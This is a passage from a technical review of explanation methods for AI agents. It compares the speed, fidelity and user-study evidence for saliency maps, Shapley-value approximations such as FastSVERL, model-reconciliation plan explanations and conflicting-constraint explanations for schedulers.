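For agents whose input is a list of numbers, Xiong and colleagues proposed TabularSHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees. In a basketball game with 520 inputs, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while two of the other methods took about 10 seconds. Across four games, it won seven of eight comparisons in which inputs were masked completely, but only one of eight in which noise was added to them. Its explanations are faithful to the agent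 only to the extent that the trees reach their outputs the way the agent does.

Perturbation-based maps are still slow for the newest agents, because the agents have grown as hardware has become faster. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied random masks to a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. One decision took 0.079 seconds. A map took 2.59 seconds with 50 masks, 5.18 with 100 and 10.35 with 200. Hiding each of the 768 image regions separately would take about 40 seconds at the same speed.

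Zhang and colleagues consider the method suitable only for analysis after the event. To test fidelity, they altered the background and checked whether the map changed more when the robot's action changed more. The correlation averaged 0.71 for their maps and 0.56 for maps of the network's attention weights, which need just one run. The extra computing gave a moderate improvement on this measure. The maps were also useful in practice, because the robot succeeded less often when they highlighted more of the irrelevant background (a correlation of −0.77).

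They chose 100 masks because their error measure was lowest there and rose again at 200. The rise is odd, since averaging over more random masks should make a map less noisy. It suggests that the error measure captures something other than the map's accuracy.

Another way to save time is to train a second network to draw the maps. The network in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) was the fastest of the methods the paper compared, because each map takes just one run of the image classifier and one of the second network. It also passed the randomised-network check. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains an explainer network too. Both papers design their networks to do well on fidelity tests such as insertion and deletion. This makes high scores on those tests weaker evidence of fidelity, because the networks may have learned to exploit the tests' flaws.

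*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations by prediction rather than by hiding pixels. In its benchmark, a language model reads a written explanation of an agent in Crafter, an open-world survival game, and predicts what the agent will do in a new situation. This automates the prediction test that researchers give to people, but an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

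### Whether the maps help people

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested saliency maps on 133 people. Participants watched short videos of three Pac-Man agents with different goals. One agent had learned from the normal game score, another only from eating power pills, and the third from the game score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

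Each video showed five moments of play. For half the participants, the researchers picked the moments at random. For the others, a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked varied moments in which the choice of action mattered most, as shown by a large gap between the highest and second-highest q-values. Within each half, some participants saw a green saliency map over the video and others did not.

Participants chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf, a test of whether they trusted the better one. They also picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones.

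| Video | Chose the better agent | Score for important objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random moments with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important moments with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Choosing important moments significantly raised the score for objects, both with and without maps, and helped people without maps choose the better agent. Adding maps produced no significant improvement on either task. The closest result was the rise from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). With random moments, people who saw maps got a lower score for objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement there (p = 0.965), and a test for harm on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.035. With this many comparisons, that suggests the maps may have done harm but doesn't establish it.

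Maps may have helped a little with the harder task of describing each agent's strategy in one's own words. Among people who saw important moments, the average score was 2.13 points with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). The improvement came mainly from people noticing that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps. In pilot tests, an agent that had not yet learned what was important had widely spread attention, and some people thought it must be good because it considered more information.

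The researchers produced these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network in a single pass, rather than with perturbations. In the randomised-network check, the maps depended too little on the last layers and couldn't distinguish between actions. A map specific to the chosen action might have helped more, although SARFA's result in the Ms. Pacman study gives little reason to expect it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), a follow-up, replaced the maps with a breakdown of the rewards that the agent expected.

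Picking the moments also takes very little computation, since the agent calculates its q-values anyway. Mapping only those moments would make perturbation-based maps much faster to produce. The program chose from 10,000 recorded decisions, and mapping all of them with one-pixel occlusion would take about 30 hours at the speed that Huber, Limmer and André measured. A summary contains about 105 decisions, which would take 19 minutes. Huber, Weitz and colleagues suggest showing people the summary first and a map only when they ask for one, which would reduce both the computing and how much people have to take in.

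## Shapley values: exponential cost and learned approximations

When either of two features is enough to determine an agent's action, occlusion and other perturbation methods can miss both, because hiding one changes nothing while the other remains. Shapley values avoid this by measuring the effect of adding each feature to every subset of the others. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so exact values require too much computation for most agents.

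### Credit for one decision

The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every subset C that leaves out i. To explain an action, v(C) is the probability that the agent takes it when it knows only the features in C. The second bracket is what feature i adds to that probability. The first is a weight, which makes the result an average over all the orders in which someone could reveal the features one by one.

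Suppose the vacuum cleaner that docks whenever the light is dim spends 60% of its time in bright light with plenty of charge, 10% in bright light with low charge, 10% in dim light with plenty of charge and 20% in dim light with low charge. Its owner asks why it docked when the light was dim and its charge was low.

With no features known, the probability of docking is 0.30, the share of time spent in dim light. It rises to 1 if the light is known to be dim. If only the low charge is known, the probability is 20 ÷ (10 + 20), or 0.67, because low charge usually occurs in dim light.

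| Order of revealing | Added by light | Added by charge |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then charge | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Charge, then light | 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 | 0.67 − 0.30 = 0.37 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The two credits add up to 0.70, the whole rise from 0.30 to 1. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other way of sharing credit satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as equal credit for equal contributions.

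Charge still gets a quarter of the credit, although the network does not use it, because of how the example defines v(C). A policy normally needs every feature, so, as *ReShap* (2026) points out, a method has to define what the agent would do with only some of them. The example uses the *conditional* definition, which averages over the states that match the known features. The *marginal* definition instead fills in the missing light level from all the robot's states, whatever their charge. Under this definition, knowing that the charge is low leaves the probability at 0.30, and light gets the full 0.70.

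Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, prefer the conditional definition. They argue that the marginal definition can give the policy impossible combinations of features, such as a game board that could never arise, and that the policy's response to these is meaningless. They also expect few neural networks to ignore a feature completely. But in the vacuum cleaner example, every combination of light and charge is possible, and the marginal definition exposes the flaw that the conditional one partly hides. Both results are exact Shapley values, so an exact calculation doesn't guarantee fidelity.

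### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that feature credits can explain. An explanation of *behaviour* divides the probability of an action among the features. An explanation of an *outcome* divides the agent's expected return among them, counting only the effect each feature has through the agent's choice in a given state. An explanation of a *prediction* divides an estimate of that return.

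Their example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a sign that gives a direction and a distance. At the first, the sign points right and gives 10 miles. The car turns right, though the route to the left is just as short. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a wrong turn ends the trip. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for arriving, so it can expect a total of 8 points starting from the first junction and 9 starting from the second. Direction and distance get equal credit at both junctions, because either is enough to identify the junction.

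| Credit for each feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but not how many points it gets, so the outcome credits are zero. The prediction credits are negative because 8 points is below the car's average of 8.5. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn at random and score an expected 4 points instead of 9, and the difference is divided between the two features.

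According to Beechey and colleagues, several earlier studies calculated credits for an agent's estimated return, but these credits can't explain its behaviour. They illustrate this with a position in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every prediction credit is zero. The outcome credits in the same position go mainly to the two opposing marks that the agent must block.

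### What an exact answer costs

Computing an exact explanation requires v(C) for all 2ⁿ subsets C of the features. Each v(C) is an average over the agent's |S| possible states, so the total is on the order of 2ⁿ × |S| terms.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses versions of Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and gets clues after each guess. The features are the letters and clues on the board. The table gives the number of terms for each version and the time they would take to compute at a billion terms per second.

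| Code length and guesses | Features | Possible states | Terms per explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters, 2 guesses | 8 | 53 | 13,568 | 14 microseconds |
| 3 letters, 3 guesses | 15 | over 100,000 | over 3 billion | over 3 seconds |
| 4 letters, 4 guesses | 24 | 43 million | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 8 days |
| 4 letters, 5 guesses | 30 | 3.5 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 120 years |
| 4 letters, 6 guesses | 36 | 280 billion | 2 × 10²² | 610,000 years |

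Outcome explanations take even more computation, because the program has to estimate the agent's return separately for each combination of state and subset of features. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) notes that in a linear model, each feature's credit can be its weight times its value, but few agents are simple enough for this shortcut.

### Sampling and its error

A program can average over a small random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each order, it reveals the features one at a time and records what each adds. In the vacuum example, charge adds 0.37 in one order and nothing in the other, so single draws have a standard deviation of 0.18. The standard error after m draws is 0.18 ÷ √m, which is about 0.018 after 100 draws and 0.009 after 400. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much computing.

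Sampling error can change which feature looks most important. Suppose two features have true credits of 0.05 and 0.03, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The estimates will be in the wrong order about 24% of the time, so two users who ask the same question may be told different main reasons.

Sampling methods are much less sensitive to the number of features than exact calculation is. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) describes one whose model runs grow in proportion to n ÷ ε², where ε is the permitted error across all n credits together. The number of runs also depends on the sampling method. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) compared several on classifiers with 12 to 96 features. To reach the same accuracy, the popular KernelSHAP method needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs, while the best alternative needed 200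 to 500.

Sampling also makes it practical to assign credit to things other than features. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns credit to each action by each agent, so ten agents acting for 50 steps would give 500 contributors and 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets. With sampling, computation grows only linearly with the number of actions. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) divides a team's reward among its members, but reports that sampling is still slow and that the resulting averages can't explain a particular action or episode.

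Sampling more orders doesn't correct errors in v(C). *MeClear* (2026) samples orders to assign credit to a language-model agent's stored memories. Its error analysis covers only this sampling and treats the estimated value of each set of memories as fixed. If those estimates are wrong, the credits will converge to the wrong values.

For agents, the main drawback of sampling is that it has to start again for every state and whenever the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek therefore trained neural networks instead.

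### FastSVERL's two networks

Their method, FastSVERL, adapts FastSHAP to agents. To explain behaviour, it trains two networks in turn.

The *characteristic model* learns v(C). It sees a state with some features masked and tries to predict the probability that the policy gives to an action in the full state. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of

[π(s, a) − v̂(C)]²,

where π(s, a) is the true probability of action a in state s and v̂(C) is the network's guess. If it sees only that the vacuum cleaner's charge is low, the right answer is 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.67, which is exactly v(C).

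The *Shapley model* sees the full state and outputs a credit φ̂ᵢ for every feature in one pass. For random subsets C, training reduces the average of

[v̂(C) − v̂(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ]²,

where ∅ means that no features are known and the sum covers the features in C. In the vacuum example, this pushes the credit for light towards 0.70 and the credit for charge towards 0.37. These add up to 1.07, but there is only 0.70 to share out. The program therefore subtracts half of the excess from each, which gives the correct 0.52 and 0.18.

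Errors in the characteristic model carry over to the Shapley model. Suppose the characteristic model puts the probability of docking with low charge at 0.57 instead of 0.67. The same steps then give credits of 0.57 for light and 0.13 for charge. Both credits are wrong by 0.05, even though the Shapley model fits its targets with zero loss.

Outcome explanations need a further network between the two to estimate the agent's return when it acts on partial information. This network adds another source of error, and Beechey and Şimşek have no proof that its training converges.

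They checked outcome explanations against exact values in the smallest Mastermind game. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three networks, and networks that relied on an earlier network's approximations were less accurate than those given exact values. A mean squared error of 0.01 is equivalent to a root mean squared error of 0.1. Returns in this game range from −2 to 1 and credit is split among eight features, so an error close to that limit could easily change the features' ranking.

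### Low loss in the largest games

The characteristic model converged after about 1.18 million training updates in the 36-feature game and 1.10 million in the 24-feature game. The Shapley model took about 0.71 million and 0.73 million, respectively. The 36-feature game has about 6,500 times as many possible states, so these similar counts are the best evidence that the method can handle large problems.

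This may be partly because the networks train on boards that the agent encounters, and it encounters few of those states. The largest game has only 81 possible codes, so an agent that always made the same guess on the same board would see at most 406 boards before its last guess. In a different test, where an agent moved around grids with up to several dimensions, the number of updates did grow with the number of states, but the number of features had little effect.

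Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute in the large games, so Beechey and Şimşek could report only the training loss, and they warn that it doesn't measure accuracy. The characteristic model's loss can't reach zero even if its answers are perfect, because the masked features leave real uncertainty. The Shapley model's loss measures agreement with the characteristic model, which may be wrong.

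The size of the loss is also hard to judge. The characteristic model's final loss was 0.0037 in the largest game. If the agent always picks one of the 81 possible guesses with certainty, a network that ignored the board and gave every guess a probability of 1/81 would have a loss of about 0.012. The trained network clearly learned something, but its loss is low in large part because there are so many possible guesses.

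They also checked the credits for one position. The three most recent guesses, which were enough to narrow the code down to one B and three Cs, got most of the credit, and the empty rows got none. This looks sensible, but the check tests plausibility, and an unfaithful explanation could pass it.

### Replacing a network with single samples

Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the characteristic model. To get a training target for v(C), the program picks one recorded state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability there. For a vacuum cleaner with low charge, the target is 1 in two-thirds of cases and 0 in the rest, so each target is badly wrong but their average is right. In the smallest Mastermind game, leaving out the model halved the total training and produced credits as accurate as those trained on exact values.

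*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains why such crude targets can work. Random noise in the targets slows training but doesn't change what the network learns, whereas a consistent error makes it learn the wrong values. An imperfect characteristic model makes the same error every time, so it does more lasting damage than noisy single samples. In the paper's test on an image classifier, a network trained on rough estimates was about as accurate as running KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the estimates used about a tenth as many samples. Training on estimates from a sampling method with a known consistent error gave poor results.

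For agents, the variant saved little training on outcome explanations, where most of the training goes into the network that estimates returns. It also needs recorded states that match the known features. If 30 of 36 features are known, the only match may be the state being explained, and the six unknown features would then wrongly appear to make no difference.

### Agents that are still learning

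If an agent keeps learning, its explanations go out of date. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent in the smallest Mastermind game and varied how many times they updated the networks for each update to the agent. With one or two network updates, the error jumped when the agent's play improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low.

Keeping the explanations accurate may therefore take several explanation updates for each step of the agent's learning. Reusing data from the agent's earlier policies avoids collecting more, but it made explanations less accurate than using data from the current policy, even after the researchers reweighted the old data to correct for the difference.

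### The break-even calculation

Training a network to estimate Shapley values saves time overall only if it then produces enough explanations to make up for the training time. Jethani and colleagues measured these times for an image classifier. FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train on a set of small photographs and then explained 1,000 of them in 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes for the same 1,000, so FastSHAP made up its training time after about 1,530 explanations. On a second set of photographs, it needed only about 135. GradCAM, a fast gradient-based method that doesn't estimate Shapley values, explained the first 1,000 photographs in 0.38 minutes, so FastSHAP would need about two million explanations to make up its training time compared with GradCAM.

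Beechey and Şimşek did not record run times for FastSVERL or compare it with other methods, so the following numbers are only illustrative. They assume that each of the 1.89 million updates for the largest game takes a millisecond, that the trained network takes a millisecond per explanation, and that sampling takes two seconds per explanation.

| Illustrative case | Training | Sampling, per explanation | Break-even |
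|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1,890 seconds | 2 seconds | about 950 |
| Single samples halve the training | 945 seconds | 2 seconds | about 470 |
| User wants half the sampling error | 1,890 seconds | 8 seconds | about 240 |
| Full retraining every week for a year | 98,300 seconds | 2 seconds | about 49,000 a year |

An engineer explaining every step of a single 1,000-step run would pass the basic break-even point immediately, but a supervisor who asks five questions a day about an agent that changes weekly would never reach it. The third row also depends on the network being accurate enough to replace the better sampling, which nobody can check in the largest game. A network can still be worth training below the break-even point if users can't wait two seconds for an answer.

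### Whether people can use the credits

Beechey and Şimşek call user studies essential but did not run one. FastSVERL's speed is not evidence that its explanations help anyone.

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values reveal neither causes nor the agent's internal reasoning, though readers may infer both. In an earlier paper on a taxi-driving agent, they swapped the credits for its two coordinates by mistake and still wrote an interpretation of them. In their Minesweeper example, unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome credits, which might mean that seeing them as unopened made the agent more likely to open them. A separate set of behaviour credits supported this reading, but the outcome credits alone could not have established it.

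Users can't get a general picture of an agent by averaging a feature's credits across states, either. Beechey and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a feature's credit for any action averages exactly zero over the states the agent visits. In the vacuum example, dim light raises the probability of docking and bright light lowers it, so the credits cancel out in the average. Showing the credits for many separate states would avoid this but give users far more to take in.

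There is almost no direct evidence on whether Shapley values help people understand agents. The strategy-game study with eight experts included them but had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether they helped. Outside research on agents, *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports how experts reacted to Shapley charts for automated decisions about customers. One said that the charts made the model understandable. Others called them "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought they could mislead. These opinions have the same weaknesses as all ratings, but they give no reason to assume that people can understand the charts without further explanation.

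Two studies of classifiers use methods that would also suit agents. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) asks readers to choose the correct meaning of a feature's percentage from four options, which would reveal whether they mistake a Shapley value for the effect of changing that feature alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies how accurate the highlighted features are, then asks people to predict the system's answers. For an agent small enough that its Shapley values can be computed exactly, the same approach could show how much approximation error readers can tolerate, and therefore how many samples or training updates the approximation needs.

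## Explaining plans and schedules by search

Some agents plan with an explicit model that lists each action's requirements, effects and cost. As with goal-plan trees, the main difficulty in explaining these agents' plans is choosing which of the model's many facts to mention. A program can make that choice by solving a second search problem, which sometimes takes longer than finding the plan.

### Corrections to the user's model

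A good plan can look foolish to someone with mistaken beliefs about the agent. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, therefore treat an explanation as a set of corrections to those beliefs. In *model reconciliation*, a program compares the planner's model with the user's and looks for corrections that make the plan look optimal to the user. An explanation is *complete* if

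C(π, M) = C*(M),

where M is the user's model after the corrections, C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in that model, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan the model allows.

Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, which has to carry a block to another place. Fetch may topple if it drives with its arm out and its body raised. Its plan therefore has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, drive, and put the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger expects three steps and sees no point in tucking the arm. The user's model lacks three facts:

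- A: Fetch can drive only with its arm tucked.
- B: Fetch can drive only while crouching.
- C: Tucking the arm also makes Fetch crouch.

Three possible corrections give eight combinations, including none at all. If every step costs the same, they have these effects:

| Corrections | Steps in the cheapest plan the user can see | How Fetch's four-step plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Too long |
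| A | 4 | Optimal |
| B | 4 | Unworkable, since Fetch never seems to crouch |
| C | 3 | Too long |
| A and B | 5 | Unworkable, for the same reason |
| A and C | 4 | Optimal |
| B and C | 4 | Optimal, tied with crouching instead of tucking |
| A, B and C | 4 | Optimal |

The *full model difference* lists all three corrections. It is always complete but can be very long. A *plan-specific patch* covers only the actions in the plan. For Fetch, it also contains all three corrections, because they all concern driving or tucking. But a patch can leave out what the user needs. A user who wrongly believed that Fetch could throw the block would still think throwing was quicker, because the plan includes no throwing and so the patch would not correct that belief.

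The *shortest complete explanation* is A alone. But if the user later learns B, they will expect Fetch to crouch as a separate step, and the plan will look unworkable. The *shortest lasting explanation*, which Chakraborti and colleagues call "minimally monotonic", stays complete whatever other corrections the user learns later. Here it consists of two corrections, either A and C or B and C.

The *approximate* version replaces the test for optimality with three simpler checks. The plan must work in the corrected model. Either its cost must be lower than before the correction, or the plan the user expected must no longer work. Every step must achieve something that a later step or the goal requires. A plan can pass all three checks without being optimal, so the approximate version may be incomplete.

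Every correction must also agree with the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the planner could justify its plan with corrections that are false according to that model.

### How long the search takes

The program finds the shortest complete explanation by starting from the user's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, then triples, until the plan looks optimal. Each trial involves solving a planning problem. It finds the shortest lasting explanation by starting from the planner's model and looking for the largest set of facts it can safely leave out. If leaving out certain facts means the plan no longer looks optimal, the program can skip every larger set that contains them. On four problems with 10 differences, skipping these sets reduced the number of models it examined from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

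Chakraborti and colleagues timed the methods on four problems from each of three standard planning domains: stacking blocks, exploring with a rover and delivering packages. They created the user's model by deleting random requirements and effects from the planner's model. The table gives the number of corrections, with search time in seconds in brackets. The full difference and the patch need no search.

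| Explanation | Complete? | Blocks | Rover | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference | Yes | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Plan-specific patch | Not always | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Shortest complete | Yes, but later facts can overturn it | 2–3 (12–127) | 1–2 (13–105) | 4–5 (71–100) |
| Shortest lasting | Yes, whatever the user learns later | 3–5 (305–1,101) | 1–2 (2,018–3,801) | 4–5 (9–14) |
| Approximate | Not always | 2–3 (12–119) | 1–2 (13–103) | 3–4 (36–64) |

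Searching cut the rover explanations from 10 corrections to one or two. For the rover, the lasting explanations were no longer than the shortest complete ones, but took at least 19 times as long to find. For packages, they were quicker to find, because leaving out almost any fact spoiled the plan and so the search soon ended.

The approximate version saved almost no time on the blocks or rover problems, possibly because it still computed an optimal plan at each step to decide which corrections to try next. On two package problems, it cut the time from nearly 100 seconds to 36 by returning incomplete explanations, with three corrections where the shortest complete explanation had five.

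Search time also rises steeply with the number of differences between the models. In a separate test with blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues increased the differences from 3 to 10. The time to find the shortest complete explanation rose from 2.2 to 48 seconds on one problem, and from 18 seconds to almost two hours on another. Users with the most misconceptions may therefore wait longest for an explanation. The program finishes sooner if a short explanation exists, since 10 differences allow only 10 single corrections and 45 pairs.

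### Studies with people as explainers and judges

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In its scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside relies on an outdated map. Rubble has blocked some routes, and others have opened.

In one study, 22 students played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and the commander's map, and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that the plan was correct and optimal. Twelve students received only this instruction, and they most often marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the shortest complete ones. People can evidently find such explanations on small maps, but they may not choose them unprompted.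 The researchers suggest that marking every difference was easy because the maps differed little and there was no time limit.

Students agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the plan with a route the commander might have expected.

In another study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. When they asked for an explanation of the robot's best plan, they received at random the full difference, the patch or the shortest complete explanation. A large majority of their judgements after explanations were correct. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

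These results are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. After a full difference or a shortest complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so participants could have made no mistakes by always giving that answer. The patches are a better test, because on five maps they proved only that the plan would work, and participants still tended to judge correctly. But no group judged the same plans without explanations. Since participants did well with all three kinds of explanation, the study also gives little reason to think the shortest is the easiest to understand.

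A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the commander expects, but its plan may then have a much higher cost. In the 2018 study, the robot's best plan had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. A compromise plan had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while a plan that looked optimal on the commander's map had a cost of 16. Participants still requested explanations for about a third of the plans that looked optimal to them. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the mental effort of checking a route.

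### When the user's model is unknown

In all these experiments, the program already had the user's model. The 2017 paper acknowledges that a program would normally have to learn it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot has this model, because users would have to spell out everything they believe. Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, raise the same doubt about programs that compute a robot's exact movements. Such a program may be unable to tell which physical constraints a user has overlooked.

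One way around the problem is to prepare for several possible users. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for every model on a list of candidates. Suppose Fetch's program has no information on whether the user has already learned B. Correction A is enough for a user who hasn't, but it makes the plan look unworkable to one who has. Giving A and C works for both. A lasting explanation computed for the least informed user also works for anyone who already knows some of the missing facts. The uncertainty makes the explanation longer, and the user may still have a misconception that isn't on the list.

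Besch and colleagues infer the user's mistake from the question. If someone asks a wheelchair-mounted robot arm why it can't grasp a "greenish cup", a language model identifies the object and the action, then searches the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. Does the robot know this type of object?
2. Is the action in fact possible now?
3. Has the robot detected such an object nearby?
4. Is some unmet requirement blocking the action?

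The search stops at the first answer that explains the disagreement, for example that the robot hasn't detected a green mug. This method doesn't require a complete model of the user, but it explains why an action isn't possible, not why a whole plan is optimal.

The user can also correct the robot. If it says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can tell it that the drawer is closed. Model reconciliation as defined in 2017 changes only the user's beliefs, so a robot with a faulty map would pass its error on to the user even if its explanation faithfully described its reasoning.

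Even a user with the right model may not see that a plan is the best one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that the method assumes a perfectly rational user, and suggests showing an example of a costlier plan or letting the user name an alternative. If the user names one, the explanation only has to show that the chosen plan costs no more. For some problems, this comparison is the only realistic aim. Hybrid systems mix discrete choices with continuous quantities, and no program can find the optimal plan for every such system. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* therefore questions whether explanations should require optimal plans.

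### Finding the constraints that conflict

Schedulers can explain why they rejected a user's alternative without a model of the user. Many use *mixed-integer linear programming*, which minimises a cost subject to linear constraints, with some quantities restricted to whole numbers. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, take the original constraints and add two more. One imposes the user's alternative, and the other requires a result at least as good as the original optimum:

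f(x) ≤ f*,

where f(x) is the cost of a new solution x and f* is the lowest possible cost in the original problem.

If these constraints can all hold, the alternative is as good as the scheduler's choice. If they can't, the program looks for an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were removed. If the set includes the cost limit, the alternative is allowed but worse; otherwise, it breaks the rules.

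Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, give an example from a six-semester degree that starts in autumn. The scheduler has put Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it isn't in semester 4. These rules conflict with the student's alternative:

- Students can take Programming Fundamentals only once.
- It must come before Programming Techniques.
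- It must come before Object Oriented Programming.
- One of those two courses must come before Operating Systems Programming.
- Operating Systems Programming is compulsory.
- It runs only in autumn.

With Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, Operating Systems Programming could start no earlier than semester 6, which is in spring. Dropping any one of the six rules would allow the alternative. Semester 3 would have been as good as semester 2, and the program correctly finds no conflict there.

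The published answer lists eight rules, adding two that restrict Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming to spring. As printed, that set is not irreducible, because the six rules above already conflict. The spring-only rules belong to a different irreducible set, where they replace the autumn-only rule. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so two users with the same question could receive different, equally valid reasons.

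A simple way to find an irreducible set is the *deletion filter*, which removes each constraint in turn and puts it back only if the remaining constraints no longer conflict. This takes one test per constraint but doesn't necessarily find the smallest set. Lera-Leri and colleagues compared CPLEX, a commercial solver with its own fast method, with a program that guarantees the smallest set. CPLEX's set was as small as possible in about 70% of cases and had more than two extra constraints in only 7%. Guaranteeing the smallest set took 40,000 times as long on average, which is hard to justify when it saves so little reading.

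### Time overhead

Lera-Leri and colleagues measure the cost of an explanation relative to the cost of the original solution:

time overhead = (time to find the conflicting set) ÷ (time to solve the original problem).

The 2025 paper covers 11,520 questions about project schedules with 30 to 90 activities, and 1,920 about auctions in which people bid for combinations of goods. The 2026 paper adds 5,900 questions about degree plans for 118 target jobs.

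| Problem | Time per explanation | Time overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Project scheduling | 3.3 s (median) | 6.7% (median) |
| Degree planning | about 0.01 s | near 100% (average) |
| Auctions with 20–50 bids | up to 0.02 s (average) | far below 100% |
| Hardest type of auction with 100–200 bids | 550 s (average) | 2,000% (average) |

The ratio varies because solving a problem and explaining its solution involve different work. To solve a problem, a program must find the best solution and prove that nothing beats it. When it explains the solution, it already knows the value of the best solution and only has to show a conflict, but it may have to test many sets of constraints. Project schedules took a median of 31.2 seconds to solve, and a question about one activity may conflict with a few constraints that the solver can isolate quickly. Degree plans took only about 0.01 seconds to solve, so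 there was little time to save. In auctions, many overlapping bids may together determine whether an alternative can earn as much, which could make each test nearly as hard as the original problem.

These reasons are partly conjecture. Lera-Leri and colleagues do not establish why some questions take much longer than others, such as why an activity doesn't finish before a certain time. The comparison between project scheduling and degree planning is also between a median and an average, and a few slow cases can raise an average. Only a quarter of the degree explanations took more than twice as long as solving.

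A low ratio doesn't guarantee a short wait. An overhead of 6.7% adds about 11 minutes to a schedule that takes 10,000 seconds to solve, while an overhead of 100% is unnoticeable if solving takes a hundredth of a second. The ratio is more useful for choosing between finding the conflicting constraints and solving the whole problem again with the user's alternative imposed. Solving again might take about as long as the first time, in which case finding the conflicting constraints is quicker when the overhead is well below 100%. Above 100%, solving again may be quicker, and it shows how much worse the alternative is, though not why.

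The figures also leave out the time a language model takes to put the constraints into words. Lera-Leri and colleagues consider this time negligible compared with the longest searches. For degree planning, though, putting them into words could easily take longer than the 0.01-second search.

Brandão and colleagues demonstrate a case where explaining took longer than planning. A motion planner with a 10-second limit took a robot round one side of a table, and the question was why it hadn't gone round the other. The program answered by running the planner again until it found such a route, which took about 30 seconds, an overhead of around 300%. The explanation was that the planner would have found that route with a 30-second limit.

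### Evaluation with users

Brandão and colleagues asked 29 experienced roboticists to rate this explanation and three others. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each of the four, while the roboticists gave a median of 4 to how well the planners they already used explained failures. The comparison is loose because they rated the new explanations on specific examples and their own planners from memory. Three participants said that the explanation about the time limit should also give the reason the other route took longer to find, such as a narrow passage.

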